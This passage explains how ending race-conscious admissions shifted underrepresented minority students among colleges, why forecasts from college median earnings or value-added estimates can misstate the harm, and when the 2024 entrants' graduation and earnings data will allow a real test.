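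Sources disagree less about total enrolment. Insight Into Academia's *New Data Show Shifting Enrollment Patterns After End of Race-Conscious Admissions* describes a report by Class Action, an advocacy group, on more than 3,000 colleges. The report found that underrepresented minority enrolment fell at the most selective colleges but rose at many public universities. The College Fix's *Black enrollment shifts not shrinks after affirmative action ban* cites the same report to emphasise that students moved instead of dropping out of higher education. It adds that Richard Sander, a leading proponent of the mismatch hypothesis, found a similar pattern in law schools. Bloem and colleagues agree that the ruling mainly changed where students went. Determining whether the move will hurt them requires data on later outcomes as well as enrolment.

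### What a forecast from college averages assumes

Bloem and colleagues looked up each student's college and compared the colleges' average SAT scores, graduation rates, median earnings ten years after entry and estimated effects on earnings. On all four measures, underrepresented minority (URM) students entered worse-performing colleges in 2024 than similar students had in 2023, and the drops were largest among those with the highest scores. Other students saw little change. Bloem and colleagues expect URM students' own graduation rates and earnings to fall, but warn that a 1-point fall in the average graduation rate of their colleges may not lower their own rate by 1 point.

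A forecast based on median earnings assumes that a student who switches to a different college will earn that college's median. In an invented example, median earnings are $95,000 for former students of a highly selective college and $70,000 for those of a less selective one. A student with an SAT score of 1500 would earn $96,000 after attending the first and $91,000 after attending the second. The medians differ by $25,000, but her choice of college changes her earnings by only $5,000. The other $20,000 reflects differences between the two colleges' students, including their test scores, families, subjects and where they later live.

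The error carries over to the group average. Among URM students with that score, the share entering highly selective colleges fell by 8.9 percentage points. If the students who account for that drop all moved between colleges like these two, a forecast from medians would give an average loss of about $2,200 per student in the group, five times the true loss of $445.

Value-added estimates are meant to isolate a college's own effect by comparing colleges after adjusting for differences between their students. They can be too high or too low, because they cannot adjust for every difference and they describe a college's average student. For California's ban, such estimates implied a wage loss less than half as large as the one measured.

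A forecast from either measure also assigns every student at a college the same benefit, so it cannot show whether one group gains more there than another. A median misses changes at the top of the earnings distribution. If attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of a leading public university raises the chance of top-1% earnings from 10% to 15%, the 6.8-point fall in Ivy-Plus entry would mean about three fewer top-1% earners per 1,000 URM students with a score of 1500.

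### What the 2024 entrants will show, and when

| Year | Years since entry | What becomes known about the autumn 2024 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4 | Who graduated on time |
| 2030 | 6 | Who graduated within six years |
| 2031 | 7 | Employers, pay and graduate study at 25 |
| 2040 | 16 | Earnings at 34, the last age in the California study |

A researcher could build a reasonable index in about 2031, nine years before earnings at age 34 are available. To learn how outcomes at 25 predict pay at 34, she would need data on people who entered college in 2015 or earlier. Colleges admitted those students under the old rules, so she would have to assume that neither the ruling nor changes in the graduate job market had altered how much a given degree or first job was worth in later pay.

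Even in 2040, we would learn very little from the average earnings of all URM students. Bloem and colleagues' main sample contains about 480,000 URM college entrants a year, so the 2,800 who no longer entered highly selective colleges are about 0.6% of them. If each lost 25% of earnings, the group's average would fall by about 0.15%. Detecting a drop that small would take about 3.4 million people in each of two groups, according to the earlier formula, which is about seven times the sample's yearly URM entrants.

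Studying high scorers would be more informative. At an SAT score of 1400, the share of URM students entering highly selective colleges fell by 5.1 points, so the same 25% loss would lower average earnings by about 1.3%. Detecting a drop that small would take about 47,000 people per group, but only about 24,000 URM entrants a year in the sample score above 1300, so researchers would have to combine several entering classes and link their test scores to tax records. A good index could reduce the number of people needed, but combining more classes would not remove any bias in the index.

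Researchers can estimate how large that bias might be without waiting until 2040. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indexes that have matched known long-run results, and California's linked records could supply one for admissions. A researcher could build an index from the data available on the 1998 entrants by 2005, when they were 25, and compare its predictions with their actual wages up to age 34. Doing this separately for Black, Hispanic, white and Asian applicants would also show whether the index predicts the gaps between groups accurately.
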